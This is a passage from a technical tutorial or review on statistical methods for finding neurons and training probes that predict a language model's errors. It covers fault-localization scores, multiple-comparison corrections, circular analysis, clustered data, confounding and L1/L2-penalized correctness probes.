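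Accuracy when active is probably the best of these scores for finding rare warning signs, provided that the researcher sets a minimum number of active items. With only ten active items, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and among hundreds of thousands of units some will look striking by chance. Significance tests deal with this. AUROC is better for comparing units that are active on much of the data.

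AUROC also has an advantage when models have different error rates. If the example had twice as many right answers of the same kind, the unit would be active on 80 of them. Its accuracy when active would rise from 40% to 57% and its Ochiai score would fall to 0.29, but its AUROC and Tarantula score would not change. Vankadaru and colleagues studied models with error rates from 21% to 57%, so ranking the neurons by accuracy when active would have mixed up their quality with that of the models.

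### Accuracy when a neuron fires

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) measures the accuracy of two models, both now old, when a given neuron is active. This score directly relates a neuron's activation to the model's error, but Mu and Andreas used it to test whether neurons that people can describe are good for the model.

They described each neuron by a logical formula over concepts that people had labelled, such as "water or river, and not blue". They scored each description by dividing the number of inputs on which the neuron was active and the formula was true by the number on which at least one of these held. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image network that recognizes scenes, counting a unit as active only in the top 0.5% of its values. They also examined 1,024 neurons in a model that performed natural language inference,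 which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this model they used 10,000 sentence pairs and counted any value above zero as active. They left out neurons that fired on fewer than 500 pairs, which keeps the standard error of each accuracy to about two percentage points.

In the image model, accuracy tended to be higher when the active neuron was one that a formula described well, with a correlation of 0.31 across neurons. In the language model the correlation was −0.60, so the neurons that were easiest to describe tended to fire where the model did worse. Each data point in these correlations is one neuron, with how well a formula describes it as one coordinate and the model's accuracy when it is active as the other. A coefficient of −0.60 therefore does not mean that any single neuron's activation correlates with error at that strength.

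Mu and Andreas explain the reversal by the concepts their formulas could use. For images these were objects, parts, colours and scenes, which are relevant to recognizing a scene. For sentence pairs they were mostly single words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences, so a neuron that closely matches such a formula has learned a shortcut. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", a word that goes with contradiction in the training data. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly answered that the sentence contradicted "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen". This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because they predicted the mistake from the neuron's description, but adding a word changes many neurons at once, so the test doesn't isolate this neuron's effect.

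Difficulty can also confound accuracy when active, since a unit that fires on kitchens will score high if kitchens are easy to recognize.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the descriptions cover only a neuron's highest activations, and extend the method to other ranges. The accuracies from the image model also don't show what happens when a unit is moderately active. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that the original search may miss the best formula because it keeps only the ten best at each step.

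### Suspicious neurons

Fault localization in deep learning usually means finding the part of the code likely to be responsible for a fault, as in ordinary software, and *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) defines it that way. In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied it to neurons instead, again with the model's error as the target. For each neuron, they counted how often it was active and inactive on right and wrong classifications, as in the invented table. They then ranked the neurons by Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, D*.

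Eniser and colleagues tested six small image classifiers, three for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The digit networks had 150 or 160 hidden neurons each and correctly classified 95 to 97% of the 10,000 test images, making an average of 34 to 50 errors per digit. The neurons were scored separately for each class, so each score in these networks depended on a few dozen errors.

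To check the rankings, the researchers took images that a network had classified correctly and changed the pixels by at most 10% of their range to raise the activations of the top-ranked neurons. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons that had a similar spread over the layers. In the digit networks, accuracy on the altered images fell to between 13% and 40% with ten neurons from the Tarantula ranking, and to between 75% and 87% with ten random neurons. On the photographs, Tarantula and Ochiai also differed significantly from random choice, but D* did not.

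D* may have had the same weakness as Ochiai. The version Eniser and colleagues used cubes the number of wrong answers with the unit active, then divides by the number of right answers with the unit active plus the number of wrong answers with it inactive. This gives 771 for the invented unit active on 100 answers and 38,571 for the one that is always active. Eniser and colleagues offer a different explanation, that D* picked many neurons in early layers, which have less influence on the final decision.

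The experiment does not establish Eniser and colleagues' conclusion that the suspicious neurons have insufficiently trained weights. For example, among images of the digit 1, a neuron that responds correctly to the shape of a 7 will be most active on those that look like a 7, which the network is also likely to get wrong. The neuron will therefore have a high suspicion score for the digit 1, and raising its activation will make the network misclassify more 1s as 7s, even though nothing is wrong with its weights.

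### Neurons that predict the task label

To find what they call skill neurons, Wang and colleagues scored each neuron on how well its activation predicted a task's labels. For a task with two labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, they first computed the neuron's average activation on each trained vector over the training texts, which they called the baseline activation. They then treated the neuron as a classifier that predicts one label above the baseline and the other below it, and measured how often it was right on separate texts. If that share was below one half, they used one minus the share, so that inhibitory neurons could also score well. They trained the vectors five times, took the neuron's score on its best vector each time, and averaged the five scores.

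On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the best single neuron was right 91.6% of the time, nearly as often as the whole RoBERTa model with the trained vectors (91.8%). Tasks with more than two labels needed one neuron for each of several two-way splits, and a small classifier to combine them. This method came close to the model on natural language inference, with 74.7% accuracy against 76.8%, but fell well short on the sentiment of tweets, with 56% against 70%.

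These neurons also affect the network's performance. Accuracy fell much more when Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of the top-ranked neurons than when they added it to randomly chosen ones. They also applied the method to networks with random, untrained weights, where the best neurons correctly classified 52.8% of SST-2 sentences and 58.0% of longer film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. Because neurons in an untrained network can score somewhat above chance, the scores of trained neurons need to be compared with this baseline.

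A skill neuron does not necessarily detect errors. Suppose a model classifies 500 positive and 500 negative reviews and gets 40 of each wrong. A neuron that is active on exactly the positive reviews predicts the label perfectly. But the model's accuracy is 92% whether the neuron is active or not, so the neuron's correlation with error is zero and its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

A skill neuron might still help find errors, because mistakes may be most common when its activation is close to the baseline, where the two labels are hardest to tell apart. Correlation and AUROC would miss this pattern if errors were equally frequent on both sides of the baseline. A researcher could look for it by scoring the activation's distance from the baseline instead of the activation itself.

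Zhao and colleagues extend this method with their helper metric, and use Pearson's correlation instead of a threshold. Two of their three experiments still use labels. In one, the metric recorded whether a question and answer written by GPT-4 called for spatial reasoning or metaphor. In the other, it recorded whether a sentence pair was of the type that can lead a model to judge by shared words. The ten neurons with the strongest correlations on that test had correlations of 0.43 or more. These neurons show what kind of item the model is processing, but not whether it will get the item right.

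None of the three experiments uses the model's confidence, although the paper proposes it as a metric. Only the arithmetic experiment uses the model's error as its target, measured as the loss on each question.

Taken literally, the selection rule can also underrate neurons with strong negative correlations. Zhao and colleagues keep each neuron's largest correlation coefficient across the 20 trained vectors, then rank the neurons by absolute value. A neuron with a correlation of −0.6 at one vector and 0.1 at the others would therefore score 0.1. Taking absolute values before selecting the largest coefficient would fix this.

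### Ranking neurons before the answer begins

*NeuroActiSep* returns to the model's own errors. Derogar Odolou and colleagues asked three open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters factual questions and recorded all their MLP neurons at the last prompt token. They excluded refusals and built 4,000 pairs for each model, each with one right and one wrong answer to questions about the same kind of fact. Each kind of fact is therefore equally common among the right and wrong answers, so a neuron cannot score well just by responding to a kind of fact on which the model is weak.

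Their score is a difference between two averages:

score = |average of δ on wrong answers − average of δ on right answers| × length of the neuron's output weights

The models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which first goes through a nonlinear function. δ is the activation minus the input to that function. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose this unusual quantity by trial, because it gave the best or nearly the best results in all three models. The output weights determine how strongly the neuron writes to the residual stream, so multiplying by their length puts neurons from different layers on a comparable scale.

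Unlike a correlation, the score does not adjust for how much a neuron's values vary. Suppose two neurons have output weights of the same length, and their values of δ follow bell curves. The first neuron's averages on wrong and right answers differ by 0.5, and its standard deviation is 5. The second neuron's averages differ by 0.1, and its standard deviation is 0.1. The first neuron's score is five times as high, but its AUROC is only 0.53, against 0.76 for the second. Ranking by AUROC avoids this problem because multiplying all of a neuron's values by a positive constant does not change their order.

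Derogar Odolou and colleagues judged their ranking by training a logistic regression on groups of neurons. When the group had as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, the AUROC on held-out questions was:

| Neurons in the group | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
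| High variance but low scores | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The score separates informative neurons from uninformative ones, since the lowest-ranked group performed close to chance. But at this size, the highest-ranked neurons did slightly worse than randomly chosen ones in all three models. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many high-ranking neurons in the later layers carry overlapping information. A random group contains weaker neurons, but they may complement each other better.

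The ranking was more useful with smaller groups. The researchers kept the neurons they had already selected and trained new classifiers on other sets of questions, using groups of 4 to 256 neurons. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat random neurons from the same layers at every group size in every model, and their lead was largest in the smallest groups. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they did better in groups of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and up to 128 in Llama, but at no size in Qwen.

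A high individual score is a reason to examine a neuron, but the highest-scoring neurons may not be the best group for predicting errors. If a model had ten identical copies of its best neuron, all ten would come first in the ranking, and together they would predict errors no better than one of them.

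## Ruling out chance and confounding

A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some whose activations correlate with a model's errors by chance. Others will correlate because they respond to something that is itself correlated with error, such as the length of the question.

### How much luck can produce

Gemma 3 4B, one of the models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, has 348,160 MLP neurons. Even if none of them were related to the model's errors, testing each one at the 5% significance level would still flag about 17,400 by chance.

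With n independent items, the correlation of a neuron unrelated to performance varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.022 for 2,000 items. A single such neuron's correlation is rarely more than two standard errors (0.044) from zero in either direction. But the most extreme of 348,160 such neurons will typically be 4.7 standard errors from zero, a correlation of about 0.10. If 600 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, that neuron will have an AUROC of about 0.57.

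A neuron's p-value is the probability that a neuron with no true correlation would show one at least as strong as the one observed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a neuron passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/348,160, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which takes a correlation of about 0.12. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole search to at most 5%, but a neuron with a true correlation of 0.08 passes only about one time in twenty.

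The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms in order to find more real effects. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k × 0.05/348,160. The first k neurons pass. This controls the false-discovery rate, so on average no more than 5% of the neurons that pass are false alarms. If 1,000 neurons pass, their correlations can be as low as 0.085, and up to about 50 of the neurons are probably false alarms. This is reasonable for a list of candidates for further testing, but Bonferroni is safer for a claim about one particular neuron.

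Either correction has to account for every test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons a researcher runs, including unreported ones. A researcher who tries five token positions and three statistics on each neuron runs fifteen times as many tests as one who tries a single position and statistic.

Neither formula makes use of the fact that many neurons rise and fall together, which makes Bonferroni stricter than it needs to be. A permutation test does take this into account. The researcher shuffles the performance column, so that each item's activations now stand next to some other item's score, recomputes all 348,160 correlations and notes the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, a real correlation passes if it exceeds 95% of these chance maxima. For B shuffles, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value as

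p = (1 + number of shuffles with a result at least as strong) / (B + 1)

so 20 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Spots in its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper includes a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model, given random weights. Some components of the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences correlated with the sentiment of the reviews at the 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these weak correlations.

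Another experiment in the same paper is more worrying. Probes trained on the ordinary, trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing at every layer. Yet at no layer could a test tell their accuracy apart from that of probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. The words themselves carry sentiment, and some of this information survives a pass through random layers. Length and vocabulary can survive in the same way, and both may go with a trained model's mistakes. Shuffling therefore tests whether any association exists, while a random network tests whether training had anything to do with it. (Control tasks, which give a probe arbitrary labels to learn, are a related check.)

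### Selecting and estimating on the same data

A neuron that passes a strict test can still have an exaggerated correlation, because chance variation can strengthen the correlation enough for it to pass. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) compared temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 New York securities over ten trading days. They kept the securities with the strongest correlations and got an average of −0.87, though the temperatures would not be a sound basis for investing.

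Vul and colleagues argued that many brain-scan studies had done the same. Some had reported correlations above 0.8 between personality and activity in a voxel, a small cube of the brain image. Both measurements are noisy, and Vul and colleagues estimated from the usual reliability of each that even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of at most about 0.74. They wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and got details for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had picked voxels for their correlation with a trait and then reported that correlation from the same data.

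Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this practice "double dipping". They found at least one case of it in 42% of the 134 brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They also showed how it can make the results of a held-out test misleading. They selected voxels using all the data, then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier seemed to identify which of two tasks a person was doing with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for both the tasks and the random numbers. Accuracy in identifying the kind of object people were looking at fell to about 75%, so that effect was real but smaller than it had seemed.

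To avoid this problem, researchers can select neurons on one part of the data and estimate their correlations on another. With 1,000 items in each half, the neuron with the strongest chance correlation will have a correlation of about 0.15 in the first half and, on average, zero in the second. The second half also needs a much smaller correction for multiple comparisons, because researchers test only the selected neurons there. This procedure doesn't test stability, meaning whether both halves would select the same neurons.

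*Big Correlations in Little Studies* (Yarkoni, 2009), a reply to Vul and colleagues, blamed inflated correlations on small samples more than on circularity. If the true correlation is 0.4 and a study has 20 subjects, only observed correlations of at least 0.6 pass a test at the 0.5% level, and those that pass average 0.69. The same inflation can return after the data are split if the researcher reports only the neurons that are significant in the second half. It is better to report the second-half estimate for every neuron selected in the first half.

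Yarkoni also pointed out that a search with low statistical power makes a widespread effect look concentrated. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a true correlation of 0.08 with error. With 2,000 items and a Bonferroni correction, fewer than 500 of them will reach significance, all with apparent correlations of 0.12 or more. A researcher could easily conclude that the model's errors depend on a few hundred special neurons.

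Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, objected that Vul et al.'s argument was overstated and amounted to points the field already knew. Nichols and Vul later joined three colleagues in writing a set of questions and answers, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). All five agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but they still disagreed about whether to publish such estimates at all.

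They also agreed that a claim about people in general needs a second data set from different people, not more scans of the same ones. For language models, a claim about new questions needs different questions in the second half of the data, not more sampled answers to the old ones.

### Tokens from the same document

The calculations above assume independent items. Tokens from one document share a subject, an author and a style, so a million tokens contain less evidence than a million independent observations. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar two tokens from the same document are in the quantity that a researcher averages. For Pearson's coefficient, this quantity is the product of the unit's and the loss's deviations from their averages. With m tokens in each document,

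effective number of tokens = total number of tokens / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For a million tokens in 500-token documents, with ρ at 0.05, the divisor is 25.95 and the effective sample size is about 38,500. A correlation of 0.005 is then about one standard error from zero, whereas treating the tokens as independent would put it at five.

Treating such observations as independent is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

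For a model's average score on a test, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects the standard error directly:

SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster (for example, questions about the same passage). The products roughly cancel if the scores within a cluster are unrelated, while each cluster counts as a single observation if its scores are identical.

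Resampling by document is simpler for a correlation. From 2,000 documents, the researcher draws 2,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher keeps every token in each one, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this a thousand times. The standard deviation of the thousand correlations is the standard error. Drawing single tokens instead would break up the documents and make the standard error too small again.

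A permutation test also has to keep documents whole. If all documents have the same length, the researcher can swap complete sequences of losses between them, so that each loss stays at its original position. If the unit's activation and the loss both depend on position, the shuffled data will still contain the correlation that position produces, and the correlation in the real data has to exceed it.

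These methods need a fair number of documents. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals from clustered standard errors are unreliable for small sets of questions, and proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters instead. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares the formula with a regression that gives each cluster its own average level. The two can disagree when some clusters are much more repetitive than others, so both are worth computing.

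### Variables that go with both activation and error

Corrections for chance are no protection against confounding, because a confounded correlation is real.

In running text, position is a confounder, like token frequency. The model has little context for the first tokens of a document, so their losses are high, and a unit that activates at the start of a document will correlate with loss.

Length is a strong confounder for questions and answers. On one data set in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do.

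Differences in topic and wording can also mislead. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), several popular benchmarks put a correct and a false answer in the same prompt, and the two differ in phrasing. A classifier that sees only the text can tell them apart. If a method that uses the model's activations does no better than this classifier, its accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond phrasing.

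Partial correlation is the standard adjustment for a confounder. If x is the unit's activation, y is the error and z is the confounder, the correlation between x and y after removing the linear effect of z from both is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose a neuron's activation correlates at 0.3 with error and at 0.6 with question difficulty, and difficulty correlates at 0.5 with error. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so difficulty accounts for the whole correlation between activation and error. Adjusting for difficulty can also reveal a correlation that was hidden. If activation had shown no correlation with error before adjustment, the partial correlation would be −0.43, meaning that on equally hard questions, higher activation would go with fewer errors.

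A noisy measure of the confounder weakens the adjustment, just as a noisy baseline does. If half the variance in the measured difficulty is noise, its correlations with the neuron and with error fall to 0.42 and 0.35. The partial correlation in the first example is then 0.18 instead of zero, and with 2,000 items it is easily significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The choice of which variable to hold constant also matters. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether a confidence score, computed from the first token of an answer, merely tracks answer length. For a Llama model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, adjusting for correctness shrank the score's correlation with length from −0.16 to −0.02. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some sensitivity to length remained. To measure how much of the score's success at detecting errors comes from length, the researcher would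 instead have to correlate the score with correctness and adjust for length.

Partial correlation assumes linear relationships. Grouping items by the confounder, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with entropy, avoids this assumption. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four groups by length to test a detector that uses a model's internal states. The detector's AUROC is between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group. Among the longest tenth of outputs, the AUROC is 0.865, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 31 outputs.

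*Auditing the Judge* (2026) does the same for difficulty, using the five levels in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. With three models, this gives 15 groups, with error rates from 3.7% to 74.8%. A probe on the activations beat the model's own judgement of the answer in every group, by 0.02 to 0.19 AUROC, so the advantage is not confined to easy problems. But the levels are labels from the data set, and problems at the same level can still differ widely in difficulty for a particular model.

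### When adjustment removes a real effect

Suppose that a neuron makes the model ramble, and that rambling leads to mistakes. The neuron correlates at 0.6 with answer length and at 0.30 with error, and answer length correlates at 0.5 with error. These are the same numbers as in the example about difficulty, so adjusting for answer length again reduces the neuron's correlation with error to zero, even though this neuron causes errors. Answer length lies on the causal path from the neuron to the error, so holding it constant removes the effect that the researcher was looking for.

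The three correlations are not enough to distinguish these cases, but the order of events can help. Question length, topic and another model's loss on the same text do not depend on the neuron, so adjusting for them cannot remove its effect in this way. Answer length and the model's confidence may depend on the neuron, so adjusting for them only tests whether the neuron is associated with error in some way other than through length or confidence.

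Measuring a question's difficulty by the model's own success rate has the same problem. A neuron that disturbs the recall of certain facts lowers the success rate on questions about them, so adjusting for that rate hides the neuron's effect. Human difficulty labels avoid this problem but may miss much of what is hard for the model.

Leaving out items can also distort a correlation. Suppose that a neuron's activation and a question's difficulty both make a refusal more likely, but are otherwise unrelated. If the model answers even though the neuron is active, the question was probably easy. Among the answered questions, the neuron's activation may therefore correlate with correct answers even if it doesn't help the model answer correctly.

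### Comparing answers to the same question

A researcher can sample several answers to one question and compare the right ones with the wrong ones, without measuring the question's difficulty. The invented example below shows a unit's activations while the model writes four answers to each of two questions.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Hard question | 5 | 4, 4, 4 |

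Within each question, the unit is more active on right answers than on wrong ones, but pooling the questions makes it look like a weak sign of error. Of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, nine have the higher activation on the wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.56. In six of the pairs, both answers are to the same question, and the activation is higher on the right answer in all six. The pooled result differs because the unit is more active on the hard question, which has more wrong answers.

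*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

λ is the share of wrong-right pairs that come from the same question. In the example it is 6/16, and the between-question AUROC is 0.9. With one answer per question, λ is zero, and difficulty alone can produce any pooled AUROC, however high.

Sampling more answers per question barely changes the pooled AUROC. With 500 questions and ten answers to each, half of them right, only 0.2% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer come from the same question, so the pooled AUROC can hide a much lower one within questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a measure of model certainty that detected correct answers with an AUROC of 0.799 pooled and 0.801 between questions, but only 0.583 within questions. The researcher therefore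 has to compute the within-question AUROC separately.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) applies the method to activations. For each problem, it subtracts the average activation over all attempts, so that only differences between attempts remain. It also keeps all attempts at a problem on the same side of the train-test split. However, it chooses the best layer using the same scores it reports, which is a mild case of double dipping.

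Within-question comparison can't use questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It also can't evaluate units recorded at the end of the question, because their values are the same for every sampled answer. Such a unit may still be useful for predicting, before the model starts writing, that a question is difficult.

Comparing answers to the same question doesn't hold everything else constant either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times. A probe that read the first 48 tokens of each answer scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of same-question pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer reached its conclusion later than the wrong one in 185. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those 185 pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. Over all 237 pairs,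 it was right 71% of the time, while a simple classifier based on word counts from the same 48 tokens was right 76% of the time. The probe may have detected little more than how soon an answer would reach its conclusion.

### Choice probability

Neuroscientists had used the same kind of comparison long before. A neuron that responds to upward motion fires more when dots on a screen move up, and a monkey watching them is then more likely to report upward motion. The neuron's firing would therefore correlate with the monkey's report even if the monkey's decision did not depend on that neuron. To remove the effect of the stimulus, Britten and colleagues (1996) compared trials on which the stimulus was the same but the monkey's choice differed. Their measure, choice probability, is the chance that a neuron fires more on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other. It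 is an AUROC with the monkey's choice in place of the model's correctness.

Researchers at first took a choice probability above 0.5 as a sign that random variation in a sensory neuron affected the decision. Later work disputed this, partly because neurons share noise. If a neuron fluctuates together with others that drive the decision, it will have a high choice probability even if it has no influence of its own. *A Leaky-Integrator Model as a Control Mechanism Underlying Flexible Decision Making* describes shared noise as the main determinant of how large choice probabilities are. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated neurons that respond to an animal's own movement. They could reproduce an unusual pattern of choice probabilities either with a model that relied on correlated noise or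 with one in which the decision drew selectively on certain neurons.

The other reason is that the brain may feed the decision back to sensory areas, changing the neurons' activity. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* uses timing to tell the explanations apart. In one monkey, choice-related activity in visual area V2 appeared early and stayed roughly constant, which suggests that V2 had some influence on the decision. The time course in area V1 pointed to feedback.

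Both problems have counterparts in language models. Many units respond to the same features of a text, so a unit with no effect on the answer can correlate with one that does affect it. Each token the model writes also becomes part of its input, so a unit may respond to a mistake the model has already made. In an ordinary transformer, two samples from the same prompt have identical activations until random sampling gives them different tokens. Any difference in activation between answers to the same question is therefore a response to text the model has already written. To test whether the unit then affects the rest of the answer, a researcher can change its activation while leaving that text as it is.

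## Predicting errors from many units together

A hundred weak units can predict errors well together if they carry different information. If a unit's activations are normally distributed on both right and wrong answers, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, its AUROC is 0.56, barely above chance. The sum of a hundred such units has an AUROC of 0.92 if they vary independently, but is no better than a single unit if they are all copies of it. Real units fall between these extremes. A correctness probe learns from graded answers how much weight to give each unit, often using every coordinate of a layer.

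### Training a correctness probe

The researcher has the model answer several thousand questions and labels each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For each answer, the researcher records one layer's activations at one token, which gives 4,096 numbers for the residual stream of Llama 3 8B. Rescaling each unit's activations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 makes the error predictor's weights comparable across units.

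The usual probe is a logistic regression, which computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where the x's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns, and p is the predicted probability of a wrong answer. With two units, weights of 0.8 and −0.5, b at −1 and activations of 2 and 1, z is 0.1 and p is 0.52. If the answer turns out to be wrong, this prediction adds −ln p, or 0.64, to the training loss. Training looks for the weights that make the average of these losses as small as possible.

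The probe then needs testing on new items, because a probe with at least as many weights as training items can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. The test items also must not be closely related to the training items. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all activations from one question on the same side of the split, because those within a single chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use a stricter split. Their data consist of 30 forms of logical argument, each written out for 20 subjects, and they train on 29 forms and test on the remaining one, repeating this for every form.

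Picking the layer that does best on the test questions would inflate the test score, because the same questions would be used to choose the layer and to evaluate it. Villuri and colleagues choose the layer using only the training forms in each round. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, set aside 10,000 questions used only to choose the layer.

Anyone who wants to use p as a probability also has to check its calibration. Among answers to which a calibrated probe assigns a 30% chance of error, about 30% are wrong. AUROC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the answers are ranked. Training choices can easily disturb calibration. If 30% of a model's answers are wrong but the researcher weights the training items as if half were, a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a real error rate of 0.30, and a prediction of 0.8 to 0.63.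 Derogar Odolou and colleagues use this kind of weighting. It doesn't harm their AUROC comparisons, but their probabilities would need correcting before use.

Expected calibration error and the Brier score, the two common measures of a probe's probabilities, can disagree. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and actual rates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so it also depends on how well the probe separates errors from correct answers. If 30% of answers are wrong, a probe that always predicts a 30% chance of error has no calibration error but can't identify mistakes. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe with output entropy at predicting when shortcuts affect a model's answers to physics problems. The probe had the better Brier score (0.204 against 0.214), but entropy had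 the lower calibration error. Their AUROCs differed by 0.033, well within the margin of error.

### L1 and L2 penalties

A probe with thousands of weights also fits accidents of its training data, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights and minimize

average training loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values.

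Under L2, shrinking a weight that is already close to zero barely lowers the penalty, so weights become small but rarely vanish. Under L1, shrinking a weight by 0.01 lowers the penalty by the same amount whatever the weight's size. A unit therefore keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the training loss by more than it adds to the penalty, and most units can end up with a weight of exactly zero. This makes L1 convenient for selecting units. Derogar Odolou and colleagues mention that the study of "H-neurons", neurons associated with hallucination, used L1 to select them.

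L1 selection becomes arbitrary when units are strongly correlated. If two units are identical and the best prediction needs their weights to sum to 2, the L1 penalty is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, so the penalty doesn't determine which split is chosen. The L2 penalty is 2 for equal weights and 4 for the other two splits, so minimizing it divides the weight equally.

Near-copies are more realistic. Suppose two units correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.30 and 0.28 with error. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a linear regression on standardized columns as the probe. The regression minimizes half the average squared error plus a penalty. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, the weights are 0.20 and 0. With an L2 penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, they are 0.11 and 0.09. In a sample of a few hundred items,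 chance can easily make the second unit's correlation with error larger than the first's, and L1 would then keep the second unit and drop the first.

We can get some idea of how arbitrary an L1 probe's selection of neurons was by refitting the probe on resampled questions and counting how often each neuron is selected. A neuron selected in half the refits may have a near-copy that is selected in the others.

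### A probe weight is not a correlation

Correlated units also make the weights hard to interpret. For example, unit 1 might contain a signal of error plus noise, and unit 2 only the same noise.

| Answer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Unit 2 averages 2 on both right and wrong answers, so its correlation with error is zero. Unit 1 has a correlation of only 0.24, because the noise is much larger than the signal. But subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 removes the noise and correctly predicts whether each answer is right or wrong. The best linear probe therefore gives unit 1 a weight of 1 and unit 2 a weight of −1. On standardized columns the weights are 4.1 and −4.0, so unit 2 gets nearly as large a weight in magnitude as unit 1, even though it has no correlation with error.

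Unit 2 has a negative weight because it corrects unit 1, not because it is more active when the model is right. A search over single units would rank unit 2 last, and a strong L1 penalty can also drop it from the regression. Any λ between 0.12 and 0.24 keeps unit 1 and drops unit 2.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a simpler probe whose weights are easier to interpret. Each weight is the unit's average activation on right answers minus its average on wrong ones. In the example, unit 2 gets a weight of zero because its two averages are equal. The probe therefore can't use unit 2 to cancel the noise, so its AUROC is 0.75 instead of 1.

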